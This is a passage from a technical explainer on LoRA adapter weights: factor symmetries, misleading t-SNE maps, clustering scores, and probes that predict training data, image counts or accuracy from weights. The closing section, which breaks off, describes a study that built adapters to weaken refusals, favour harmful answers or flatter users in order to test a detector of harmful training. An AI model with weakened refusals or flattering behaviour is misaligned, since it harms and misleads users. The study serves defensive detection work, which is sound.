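A canonical form does not remove the influence of the starting values either, because they affect the product as well as the factors. Suppose two rank-1 adapters start from different random rows A, each with 1,000 entries, and take one training step on the same data. The cosine similarity of the two updates equals the cosine similarity of their output directions times that of their A's. Two random lists of 1,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the updates look almost unrelated even if their output directions agree perfectly. Longer training and higher ranks can reduce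 the effect. To measure how much of it remains in a particular collection, one can train several adapters on the same data from different seeds.

Starting every adapter from the same A makes flattened factors much easier to compare. The channels begin in the same order and at the same scale, and short training may not move them far, so G has less room to vary. But a shared A also makes unrelated adapters look alike. If A hardly changes and accounts for half of each adapter's squared length, two adapters with orthogonal B matrices still have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Subtracting the starting values before comparing removes this false resemblance. In a collection that mixes several seeds, a map of the raw factors may group adapters by seed rather than by subject.

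### The same shapes in three kinds of weights

If shared starting points make weights comparable, some of the order that researchers find in weight space may come from how they trained the models. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) tested this in *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation* by storing the same objects in different kinds of weights. They used neural fields, networks that each store a single image or shape by returning the value, such as a colour, at any given position. Fitting a separate network to each object produces one list of weights per object, each with a known category.

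The main comparison used 5,000 three-dimensional shapes, 500 from each of ten categories, such as chairs, tables and airplanes. Yang and colleagues fitted every shape in three ways, with about 30,000 trainable weights each time:

- *Standalone weights.* A small network learns the shape without a base model.
- *Additive LoRA.* A frozen base model receives the usual update, W + BA.
- *Multiplicative LoRA.* Each entry of the base model's matrix is multiplied by the matching entry of BA. At rank 1, this only turns the layer's existing inputs and outputs up or down, whereas an additive update can create connections that the base model lacked.

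All fits of one kind started from the same random values. Yang and colleagues also tried each kind with a mask, which fixes some weights at the same positions in every fit so that neurons or channels can't be swapped. For multiplicative LoRA, the fixed weights are zeros in A. In a poster, Yang and colleagues describe these shared zeros as breaking GL(r) symmetry, but some of the symmetry remains. Doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A changes neither the product BA nor the positions of the zeros.

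To test whether different starting values lead to the same weights, the researchers fitted airplanes twice, beginning the second fit from a mix of the original starting values and new random ones. As they increased the share of new values, the similarity between the two standalone networks' final weights fell roughly linearly. For both kinds of LoRA, it levelled off, so the base model did make separate fits more alike. Without the mask, however, averaging the weights of two fits worked no better with LoRA than with standalone networks. Masked multiplicative LoRA was by far the most consistent. Even from very different starting values, its final weights remained highly similar, and their average still reproduced the airplane well.

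Yang and colleagues then checked whether the weights reflected the ten categories. They grouped the weight lists without labels and scored the agreement with the true categories, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. They also predicted each shape's category in two ways, from its nearest neighbour in weight space and with a linear classifier, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

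| Weights | Agreement of groups with categories | Nearest neighbour | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 39.3% | 50.0% | 78.1% |
| Standalone, masked | 48.4% | 46.8% | 82.1% |
| Additive LoRA | 56.3% | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Additive LoRA, masked | 47.4% | 59.1% | 84.3% |
| Multiplicative LoRA | 67.1% | 85.1% | 90.0% |
| Multiplicative LoRA, masked | 56.5% | 80.8% | 84.5% |

Every row covers the same shapes, so the differences come from how the researchers stored them. Additive LoRA reproduced these shapes slightly more accurately than multiplicative LoRA, so a better fit doesn't explain multiplicative LoRA's advantage. Switching from standalone weights to multiplicative LoRA raises the nearest-neighbour score by 35 points but the linear classifier's by only 12. The standalone weights already contained much of the information about categories, but it had little influence on which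 weight lists were close together. A map of weight space that doesn't show a property is therefore only weak evidence that the weights lack it.

The mask made weights more consistent across starts but didn't organize them better by category. It lowered every score for both kinds of LoRA. Yang and colleagues conclude that how well weights separate the categories isn't directly linked to permutation symmetry. The shared starting values may be part of the reason, since they had probably removed most of the ambiguity without the mask.

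A further test ranked the methods differently again. The researchers trained a generative model on each collection of weights to produce weights for new shapes. They measured coverage, the share of real shapes that were the closest match to at least one generated shape. Coverage was 46.5% for masked standalone weights, 46.4% for multiplicative LoRA and 10.9% for additive LoRA. Weights that are good for classifying objects can evidently be very hard to generate. Multiplicative weights also didn't form a smooth space. Along a straight line between the masked weights for two face photographs, the pictures didn't always change gradually from one face to the other.

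The design gives LoRA one advantage over the standalone networks. Yang and colleagues trained the base model on the same collection of shapes that they later fitted, so it had already learned how those shapes vary. The base model also learned to represent each shape by scaling the inputs of its layers, which closely resembles what multiplicative LoRA does, so multiplicative LoRA's lead over additive LoRA might not hold for language models or image generators, whose base models learned in other ways.

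Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method requires weights to share a base model and starting values, and say that it cannot meaningfully compare weights built on different base models. Strangers who train and upload adapters may use the same base model, but they have no reason to use the same random seed.

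## Clusters and t-SNE maps of adapters

Adapters trained on similar material might lie close together if they share a base model and their weights are written in a comparable form. Papers often present evidence for this as a plot with one dot per adapter, coloured by subject, in which the colours form separate clumps. Many of these plots use t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. t-SNE usually keeps close neighbours together, but the sizes of the clumps and the gaps between them can have little to do with the original distances.

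### How t-SNE draws a map

A two-dimensional PCA map shows only the first two components. t-SNE moves points on the map until their neighbours match those in the original space.

It begins by turning distances into neighbour probabilities. For adapter i, every other adapter j gets a share that falls quickly with its distance d:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).

The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. If three other adapters lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 81%, 18% and 1% when σ = 1, and 49%, 33% and 18% when σ = 2.

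The user sets σ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have and is often between 5 and 50. For each point, the program then finds the σ that gives this perplexity. The exact definition of perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the point's shares. In the example, the perplexity is 1.7 for σ = 1 and 2.8 for σ = 2. It would be exactly 3 if all three neighbours had equal shares.

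The share that i gives to j can differ from the share that j gives to i, so t-SNE combines them into one number per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2N, where N is the number of points.

Finally, t-SNE places the dots on the page, often at random, and computes a similar number q for every pair of dots. This q is proportional to 1/(1 + e²), where e is the distance between the two dots. The program moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch

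Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ),

which is zero when the two sets of numbers agree. Drawing close neighbours far apart increases the mismatch much more than drawing unrelated points side by side.

### What the picture can get wrong

The size of a clump is unreliable because the program chooses a separate σ for each point. If the three neighbours were at distances 10, 20 and 30, it would choose σ = 10 for the same perplexity, and the shares would again be 81%, 18% and 1%. A tight group and a group ten times as loose can therefore look the same.

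The gaps between groups in a t-SNE map are unreliable because t-SNE converts distance to similarity with one curve in the original space and another on the page. Leaving overall scaling aside, a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.46 in the original space (with σ = 1) and 0.33 on the page. At a similarity of 0.01, the distances are about 3 and 10. To match the similarities, t-SNE draws close pairs closer together and moderately distant pairs much farther apart. This makes room on a flat page for points from thousands of dimensions, but it also exaggerates the separation between groups. At larger distances in the original space, the similarities are practically zero, so a group 10 units away and a group 100 units away have almost the same influence on the fit.

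With a low perplexity, t-SNE can produce clumps even from pure noise, because it can exaggerate chance differences in distance. Suppose an adapter's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 99, 100 and 101. For a perplexity of about 2.3, t-SNE sets σ to 10, which gives the neighbours 66%, 25% and 9% shares of influence. A 2% difference in distance thus becomes a sevenfold difference in influence. Such nearly equal distances are realistic for adapters, since those trained from different random values are often nearly at right angles to one another.

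A high perplexity can hide real groups. With five adapters per subject and a perplexity of 30, each adapter has four possible neighbours on its own subject, so most of its neighbours must come from other subjects. The map also depends on where the dots start. If a researcher tries several perplexities and starting layouts, then publishes the tidiest map, that choice favours maps with clumps.

*Knowledge Prompts* (2022) describes prompts that are short lists of numbers, each trained to give a language model facts about one entity. A t-SNE map of 100,000 of these prompts had well-separated clumps of companies, films, locations and so on, which the paper calls a good indication that the prompts capture similarity between entities. The clumps are unlikely to be noise, because t-SNE did not receive the entity types. But someone who zooms in on a clump and looks for what its members share will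 usually find something, and this kind of inspection doesn't count the members that don't fit.

### Checks that make a map evidence

The simplest precaution is to look for groups in the original space and use the map only to display them. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) did this with activations rather than weights. It used k-means to sort personality traits into 20 groups in the original high-dimensional space, then plotted the result with t-SNE. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

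If the adapters' true subjects are known, a purity score can replace judging the clusters by eye. Purity is the share of adapters that belong to the majority subject of their group. Suppose k-means splits three Monet adapters and three Hokusai adapters into two groups, one with all three Monets and one Hokusai, and the other with the remaining two Hokusais. The purity is 5/6, or 83%.

Purity can overstate how well the groups match the subjects, since it reaches 100% if every adapter has its own group. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this by correcting for chance. It is based on the number of pairs of adapters that share both a subject and a group. This example has four such pairs, compared with 2.8 expected by chance and a maximum of 6.5. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 32% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

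Nearest-neighbour accuracy, which Yang and colleagues reported for their shapes, can be computed without forming groups. With 140 equally common subjects, random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.7%.

A researcher can test whether chance could explain a score by shuffling the subject labels among the adapters a thousand times and recomputing the score each time. If none of the shuffled scores reaches the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Near-copies, such as several adapters of the same person, should share one label in each shuffle, or the test will make the result look more certain than it is.

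Shuffling can't rule out that something other than the subject produced the groups. If one hobbyist trained all the Monet adapters at a high learning rate and another trained all the Hokusai adapters at a low one, the groups would be real but might reflect the learning rate. Training every subject with the same mix of seeds and settings avoids this problem. When someone else trained the adapters, a researcher can at least check how well the groups match seed, rank and uploader as well as subject.

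The base model is an especially strong influence of this kind. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, studied adapters for seven versions of CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. Each of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the input, has 64 internal coordinates. Reordering them or flipping their signs consistently doesn't change what the model computes. If models trained separately end up with unrelated orders and signs, their updates for the same task should be nearly at right angles. For 12 layers with 12 heads each and two adapted matrices per layer, there are 288 blocks of 64 coordinates, and the typical cosine similarity is at most

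1/√(288 × 64) ≈ 0.0074,

provided that the blocks contribute equally. The symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the orders are unrelated, so this is an assumption about how the models were trained. But Kawamoto and colleagues report that cosine similarity to reference adapters reliably identified the base model in their experiments. A map of adapters from several base models could therefore have clean clusters that reflect the base model alone.

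The same analysis gives a reason to expect adapters that share a base model to cluster by task. All adapters for one task begin with the same gradient, so on average their early updates point partly in the same direction. This argument covers only the start of training, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished adapters will still be close.

### Style clusters in 3,360 adapters

Researchers found clusters among fully fine-tuned language models before they studied large collections of adapters. In 2023, Almog Gueta and colleagues measured the distances between 95 such models and observed loose clusters within each of three broad language tasks, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024). Liu and colleagues looked for much finer groups, based on the styles of 140 individual artists.

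The researchers trained 30 adapters per artist for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on 15 randomly chosen paintings. They kept the rank, learning rate and number of steps the same but varied the paintings and the random seed. To keep artists' names out of the captions, they generated the captions automatically and marked each adapter's style with a random code word. The main collection contained 24 adapters per artist, 3,360 in total, and the rest were used for validation and testing. They built a second collection in the same way for 25 architectural styles.

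Liu and colleagues flattened each adapter's A and B matrices into a list of 5,984,256 weights. They kept only the 2,795,520 weights from the feedforward layers, which process each position in the image separately. They then used PCA to reduce these to 149 numbers for the artists and 23 for the buildings.

The choice of layers made a large difference. On validation adapters for the artists, k-means with 140 groups had these scores:

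| Weights used | ARI |
|---|---|
| All adapted layers | 90.2% |
| Feedforward layers | 96.5% |
| Self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other | 94.8% |
| Cross-attention, which brings in the text prompt | 67.3% |

Cross-attention may score lowest because the code words were random, so no style had a consistent name. Since the scores depend on the layers, the results may not hold for other collections, as many developers adapt only the cross-attention layers.

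On test adapters not used to build the PCA, the ARI was 96.5% for artists and 99.3% for architectural styles. For comparison, the researchers ran k-means on image embeddings averaged over each adapter's training images. They tried six embedding models, including CLIP, the self-supervised model DINO and several models made for recognizing style. The best scored 89.0% for artists and 89.1% for architectural styles.

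This lead is impressive because the image embeddings used the actual training pictures, which people who share adapters rarely publish. But the lead is partly due to tuning, since Liu and colleagues settled on using only the feedforward layers, and on the number of components, by testing what worked best on validation adapters with known styles. When they included all layers, the weights did about as well as the best image embeddings.

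Adapters for the same artist also shared 37% of their training paintings on average, so some of the clustering could come from shared pictures rather than shared style. To check this with a retrieval test, the researchers trained new adapters, some on only three pictures, using paintings that weren't in the training data of any adapter in the collection. They then ranked the collection by similarity to each new adapter. The table gives the average quality of these rankings, where 100 is perfect. The researchers tested the six image embeddings under several conditions, ranging from access to the training pictures to only pictures that the adapter generated from generic prompts. The table lists the best embedding for each condition.

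| Method | Artists, 15 pictures | Buildings, 15 pictures | Artists, 3 pictures | Buildings, 3 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 98.4 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 82.4 |
| Weights after calibration | – | – | 91.1 | 86.0–86.5 |
| Images: the training pictures | 99.4 | 99.9 | 90.5 | 94.1 |
| Images: generated from the training captions | – | – | 75.6 | 92.5 |
| Images: generated from descriptions of typical works | 93.3 | 97.2 | 73.1 | 84.0 |
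| Images: generated from generic prompts | 75.0 | 81.4 | – | – |

For adapters trained on 15 pictures, the weights did about as well as the training pictures and far better than generic generated images. Using the weights also avoided generating images, which takes about 210 hours on a graphics processor for the artists' collection. The weights did worse for adapters trained on three pictures of buildings, where image embeddings of regenerated training pictures scored 92.5. In the three-picture tests, the new adapters also landed away from their groups on the map. The calibration corrects this by stretching and shifting each component, but it requires extra adapters of known style trained on the same number of pictures.

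The result therefore supports the claim that adapters of similar style lie near each other, under a distance measure tuned through a few choices. The meaning of "style" here is less certain, because a painter's works also share subjects, materials and sometimes the source of the scans. In one example, the query adapter was trained on Konstantin Somov's ornamental title pages, which look very different from his better-known oil paintings. Searching by weights retrieved Somov's adapters, which match the artist but arguably not the style, while searching by image embeddings retrieved other artists known for prints.

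Liu and colleagues also interpret the first two principal components in terms of art history. Japanese woodblock prints lie apart from Western painting, and the nearest Western genre is art nouveau, which they influenced. Rubens lies close to Van Dyck. These examples are weaker evidence than the scores, because some pairs among 140 named artists will make sense to anyone who looks for them. Image embeddings also show similar patterns. With two components, their maps had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.91 with the map of weights. With 140 components, the similarity fell to between 0.24 and 0.28, and the later components of the weights still separated artists whom the image embeddings mixed together.

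Flattened factors are hard to compare when adapters start from different values. Liu and colleagues varied the random seeds but don't specify whether this changed the starting values of A. If all adapters began with the same A, the high scores would be easier to explain, and adapters trained by unrelated people might not cluster as well.

In smaller experiments, adapters for seven kinds of object and for seven people also formed separate clusters. Twelve artists' adapters clustered for SDXL, a larger image generator, but the arrangement of the artists only weakly resembled the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the researchers fitted a separate PCA to adapters of rank 8 or 32 and aligned the signs with those of the rank-16 map, the groups largely matched, with ARIs of 98.8% and 89.9%. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on adapters from sharing sites, where the rank, training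 settings and mix of artists all vary at once.

### Personality adapters

Researchers have made similar maps for language models trained to express personality traits. *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) trained a separate adapter for each level of the five standard traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It reports that the adapters are well separated on a PCA map, and takes this as a sign that their weights capture the traits. But the map has only one dot for each trait level, and any two adapters will have different positions. To show that the separation comes from personality, the researchers would need to train several adapters per trait level from different seeds, and find that adapters for the same level lie closer to one another than to the rest.

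The model card for persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb-n-plus*, an adapter for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives a small comparison of adapters from four training runs with different seeds for a trait labelled n+, apparently high neuroticism. The six pairs of n+ adapters had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12, compared with about 0.03 for four pairs of an n+ and an n− adapter. The card describes the n+ adapters as nearly orthogonal, independent solutions. They are nearly orthogonal, but the same-trait pairs were still more alike than the opposite-trait pairs, which is what matters for clustering. The card also reports a normalized distance, which was about 1.33 for both comparisons and would have shown no clusters.

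Even a small cosine can be meaningful for adapters. *Mostly Reading* (2026) gives a reference cosine for two adapters that receive the same gradient and whose random A matrices hardly move. Under the one-step formula ΔW = −ηgAᵀA, it is about r/n, where n is the number of inputs, or about 0.001 for rank 4 and 4,096 inputs. According to the paper, the average cosine can exceed this value only if the A matrices have moved towards shared input directions. If the model card's figures compare the updates, the n+ adapters have moved well beyond LoRA's default, but this is only suggestive with so few pairs and one trait.

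A larger study, *Persona Cartography* (2026), treats a model's persona as a position in a space of the five traits. The researchers trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each trait. They report that each adapter changed its target trait more than the others, although the traits were not completely independent. Scaling an adapter's ΔW up or down strengthened or weakened the trait, and multiplying ΔW by a negative number inverted the trait. A language model scored the traits, and the researchers calibrated its ratings against human judges.

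These results concern the adapters' effects and don't establish that adapters for similar personalities cluster. Together with the model card, they suggest why adapters with similar effects might not cluster. If the n+ adapters can also be inverted, an inverted n+ adapter and a trained n− adapter would both lower neuroticism. But their cosine similarity would be about −0.03, so a map would not place them together.

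### Clusters of other things

Some maps and clusters of adapters don't compare the adapters' weights. *Semantic Library Adaptation* (Qorbani, Villani and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of adapters for a model that labels every pixel in an image, for example as road or sky. The library covers 20 domains, such as city driving, fog and indoor scenes. Each adapter's position in the library is the average CLIP embedding of its training images. For each new image, the program merges the weights of the seven adapters positioned closest to it, giving more influence to the closer ones.

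A t-SNE map of these positions has one dot per adapter, and neighbouring dots belong to similar domains. The positions come entirely from the training images, so replacing every adapter's weights with random numbers would not change the map. It therefore can't show whether similar training data lead to similar weights. Qorbani and colleagues do work with the weights when they merge the adapters, and the positions may be a good way to choose which ones to merge.

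*Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a language model with a "clustering vector", which records which types of weight matrix resemble one another inside the model. To compute it, Ye and colleagues took the largest singular values of every weight matrix in one model, used k-means to divide the matrices into two groups, and averaged the group labels, 0 or 1, for each of seven types of matrix. LoRA training left the vector completely unchanged, whichever dataset they used. Because the vector groups matrices within one model, and not models or adapters, this result doesn't show whether adapters form meaningful clusters.

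This measure leaves out most of what could distinguish one training subject from another. Singular values contain no directions, and reducing each matrix to a 0 or 1 removes most of what remains. Even a large change in the singular values doesn't affect the vector unless it moves a matrix to the other group.

The complete weights also change very little in later training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compared base models with their chat and coding versions in four model families. Training changed every stored array of weights, but the average cosine similarity between corresponding blocks stayed above 0.99. A coarse summary of the complete weights would probably miss such a small change.

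Another measure in the same study did vary with the training data. Ye and colleagues multiplied out BA for each adapter and measured the spread of the entries in each type of matrix. The pattern of spreads across matrix types was nearly identical in two different language models trained on the same dataset, and it changed with the dataset. The comparison covered only two models and two datasets, so the result could be a coincidence or reflect something as simple as the length of the training examples.

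## Predicting what an adapter was trained on from its weights

A probe can detect properties too faint to make adapters cluster, because it learns from labelled examples which differences in the weights matter.

In these studies, each adapter is one example. Its label is either a fact about its training data, such as whether the person in the pictures wore glasses, or a measured result, such as its score on a science test. The probe receives only the weights, so predicting the label doesn't require running the base model.

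### Faces, birds and emotions

For W2T, Han and colleagues trained three large collections of adapters with known attributes:

- *Faces:* 10,177 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, one per celebrity, each trained on 21 pictures. The labels are 40 attributes, and an adapter has an attribute if most of its pictures do.
- *Birds:* 11,788 adapters for the same image generator, each trained on one photograph. The labels are 312 visible features of the bird.
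- *Emotions:* 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one text. The labels are 28 emotions, and a text can have several.

They compared W2T and GL-net, which both deal with the factor ambiguity, with three standard neural networks that received the raw factors: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the results on test adapters in percent.

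| Method | Faces, AUROC | Birds, AUROC | Emotions, AUROC | Faces, micro-F1 | Emotions, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, raw factors | 51.6 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| CNN, raw factors | 60.7 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT, raw factors | 49.1 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 37.3 | 14.5 |
| GL-net | 89.5 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 74.8 | 10.0 |
| W2T | 89.6 | 73.7 | 61.3 | 75.0 | 24.8 |

The last two columns make the raw-factor networks look better than they are. F1 compares the number of correct "yes" answers (TP) with the number of false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

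F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all attributes before applying the formula, so common attributes dominate it. Suppose 80 of 100 face adapters are labelled "young", 5 "wearing a hat" and 2 "bald". A program that ignores the weights and always answers "young, no hat, not bald" gets 80 correct "yes" answers, 20 false alarms and 7 misses. Its micro-F1 is 160/187, or 86%. Its macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for each attribute, is only 30%, because the F1 is zero for both "wearing a hat" and "bald". Its AUROC is 50%, because it gives every adapter the same score.

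Something like this probably happened with the ViT on faces, where its micro-F1 was 37.3% and its macro-F1 was 6.1%. When Han and colleagues tested it on adapters for another version of Stable Diffusion, its micro-F1 was the same to two decimal places. A program that gave every adapter the same answers would produce this pattern.

The evidence that LoRA weights encode information about their training data comes from GL-net and W2T. It is strong for faces, where two quite different methods agree, and reasonable for birds. Han and colleagues write that the non-trivial scores of several simpler methods on faces and birds confirm this, but by AUROC only one of the six raw-factor results on those datasets, the CNN's 60.7% on faces, is clearly better than guessing.

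The near-chance scores show that the information is hard to extract without first dealing with the factor ambiguity. It may still be in the weights, because a probe can fail to find something that is there. For emotions, even GL-net did no better than guessing, and W2T's AUROC was only 61%. One reason may be that each adapter trained on a single text for one to four passes, some of them at a very low learning rate, so its weights may hardly have changed.

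Han and colleagues also tested whether the face probes work on adapters for a similar base model. W2T, trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, had an AUROC of 89.2% on adapters for version 1.5, almost the same as a probe trained on version 1.5 adapters (89.3%). GL-net did about as well. The raw-factor networks again stayed near 50%.

Han and colleagues also compare W2T with programs that recognize attributes in photographs, though only as context. W2T was right about necklaces for 96.4% of adapters, while the best image program was right for 89.0% of photographs. This comparison is harder to interpret because an adapter has the necklace label only if most of its 21 pictures contain one. That is probably rare, so a program that always answered "no" might do as well as W2T.

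### Which objects and sources were in the training data

Training settings varied at random in the face and bird collections, but Putterman and colleagues kept them fixed in a collection based on ten dissimilar kinds of object. They trained two adapters on each of the 1,023 possible combinations of one or more objects, using one picture per object. A probe then predicted whether each of the ten objects was in an adapter's training data. Each object appears in about half of the combinations, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

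GL-net was right 90.4% of the time, while a network that received the flattened factors was right 49.6% of the time. Learning rate and number of steps can't explain GL-net's result, because they were the same for every adapter. But GL-net might have benefited from label combinations that appeared in both the training and test sets. If the researchers split the adapters at random, many test adapters had the same ten labels as an adapter in the training set. Keeping both adapters for each combination on the same side of the split would rule this out.

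A probe that received only the singular values was right 65.6% of the time, but it may have had little information about which objects an adapter was trained on. Knowing only the number of objects is enough to be right 62% of the time across the 1,023 combinations, by answering "yes" for all ten objects if the number is above five and "no" for all ten otherwise.

The same problem makes their result for language models hard to interpret. Putterman and colleagues trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on science questions from 20 sources, such as state school tests. Nineteen of the sources could be dropped, and for each adapter they dropped a random selection of between 1 and all 19 of them. The best probe was right 62.5% of the time about whether a given source was included. But someone who knew only how many sources were dropped for each adapter could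 be right 75% of the time by giving the same answer for all 19. The score therefore doesn't establish that the probe could tell one source from another.

### Predicting how well an adapter performs

For another test of W2T, Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and measured the share of test questions each answered correctly. The probes predicted this accuracy from the weights. W2T's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 99.0% with the measured values, where 100% is a perfect positive linear relationship, and were off by 0.32 percentage points on average.

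The raw-factor networks predicted accuracy well, with correlations between 71.9% and 92.2%, although they had mostly failed to predict attributes. Accuracy is presumably easier to detect in the weights than attributes are.

The most likely candidate is the size of the update. All 10,000 adapters were trained on the same data, the full ARC-Easy training set, but the learning rate varied sixtyfold and the number of passes through the data ranged from one to four. After one step of plain gradient descent, B = −ηgAᵀ, so doubling the learning rate η doubles every entry of B. A network can estimate the size of B without any information about what its directions mean. Learning rate also strongly affects results. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which covers more than 3,000 experiments, reports that results are much more sensitive to learning rate than to other settings.

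Putterman and colleagues' Qwen2 adapters, trained with learning rates that varied a hundredfold, support this explanation. A probe given only the singular values explained 98.3% of the variance in accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, compared with 98.7% for GL-net. Singular values contain no directions, so the probe predicted accuracy almost perfectly without information about the content of the update. However, size isn't always easy to extract from raw factors, and the network that received them explained only 10.7% of the variance.

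Results were similar when Putterman and colleagues predicted how well the pictures from 3,900 celebrity adapters matched their prompts, as scored by CLIP. Singular values alone explained 86.3% of the variance in the scores, and GL-net explained 88.4%. Measuring the scores directly required generating pictures from 33 prompts for every adapter.

W2T's advantage over the raw-factor networks was larger in ranking the adapters, with a rank correlation of 95.4% compared with 71.3% to 75.4%. A few failed training runs with very low accuracy can raise the Pearson correlation even if a probe can't rank the ordinary runs. W2T evidently did more than spot failures, but it could have ranked the ordinary runs by estimating the learning rate and number of passes more precisely. A useful comparison would be a program that predicts accuracy from those two settings alone.

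Judging a stranger's adapter by the size of its weight update would be risky. An adapter trained on wrong answers with sensible settings could have an update of the usual size and still perform badly.

### Counting the training images

In an early study of this kind, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) used the link between training conditions and the size of the update to try to determine how many pictures an adapter had trained on. They suggested that a picture agency could use the number for billing. An attacker who reconstructs training pictures from a model could also use it to know when to stop.

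They first trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one to six pictures with all other settings fixed, and found that fewer pictures produced larger updates. They attribute this to the model overfitting faster to a small set, which moves its weights farther in the same number of steps.

Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the singular values of the adapter's matrices in each of 132 adapted layers.
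2. For each layer, find the training adapter with the most similar singular values and note how many pictures it trained on.
3. Let the layers vote, and choose the number with the most votes.

The researchers trained the method on 15 sets of pictures and tested it on 35 others, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing the subject.

| Possible numbers of pictures | Correct | Correct using only the size of each update | Guessing |
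|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 65.3% | 17% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 85.3% | 17% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 86.5% | 20% |

In the first row, the method was off by 0.36 pictures on average. The other rows have higher scores, but their options are farther apart, so the scores don't mean that large numbers are easier to count exactly.

The result depends on the training procedure. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the training pictures, accuracy in the middle range fell from 86.1% to 59.7%. Using a different random seed for each adapter lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. An unknown learning rate would be a more serious problem, since an adapter trained on many pictures at a high rate could have an update as large as one trained on few pictures at a low rate.

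Two probes can also count pictures in different ways. In Putterman and colleagues' collection of ten objects, with one picture of each, the singular-value probe found the right number 73.1% of the time and GL-net 46.8%. GL-net appeared to identify each object and add them up. The researchers calculated from GL-net's error rate on single objects that this strategy would succeed 46.1% of the time. The same strategy would give the singular-value probe only 21%, so it must have used something else, probably the size of the update. Counting objects would give the wrong number if an adapter had trained on several pictures of the same object.

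### Finding adapters for the same task

In the retrieval test, comparing W2T's summaries of adapters worked better than comparing their raw weights, although W2T had never trained on the tasks tested. Han and colleagues took the networks they had trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy and used them to summarize 1,296 adapters for four other tasks, about a quarter for each task. Each query was an adapter trained on only a few examples of one of these tasks. The researchers ranked the collection by similarity to the query and scored the first ten results.

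The score, NDCG@10, gives a match at rank k a credit of 1/log₂(k + 1), so a match in first place counts as 1 and one in third place counts as 0.5. The total is then divided by the highest possible total. With a quarter of the collection relevant, a random ranking scores about 25% on average.

| Method | ARC-Challenge (science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | GSM8K (maths problems) | MBPP (programming) | Average |
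|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 | 35.7 |
| MLP, raw factors | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 27.8 |
| GL-net | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 | 44.0 |
| W2T | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 | 65.7 |

W2T's scores varied widely between tasks. Its best score was for ARC-Challenge, whose questions come from the same collection as those of ARC-Easy. On the maths problems it did no better than a random ranking and worse than comparing the raw weights. Han and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the task the network was trained on and the one it had to find. W2T's average also rose with the number of training examples behind each query, from 42.8% with one example to 72.0% with 256. The 65.7% in the table matches their figure for 64 examples.

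The zeros are surprising because a random ranking would almost always find some matches. GL-net's score of 0.0 on BoolQ means that none of its first ten results were correct for any BoolQ query. It must have consistently placed these queries close to adapters for other tasks.

The size of the update might explain this too. ARC-Challenge and MBPP have much smaller training sets than BoolQ and GSM8K, so their adapters trained for fewer steps. The query adapters also trained for few steps. If a network trained to predict accuracy mostly measures how far training has gone, it will match the queries with adapters from the two small datasets, whatever the query's task. GL-net and W2T scored best on these two tasks, and the MLP scored best on MBPP but only modestly on ARC-Challenge. Comparing only adapters that trained for the same number of steps could test this explanation.

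### Recognizing harmful training

A probe that could recognize harmful training would be useful to a website that hosts adapters. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested such a probe on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Ten "healthy" adapters learned to imitate good answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to favour harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. He made another ten without training, by writing changes directly into the weights. Six of these were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model flatter its users. Four adapters came from an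 earlier experiment.

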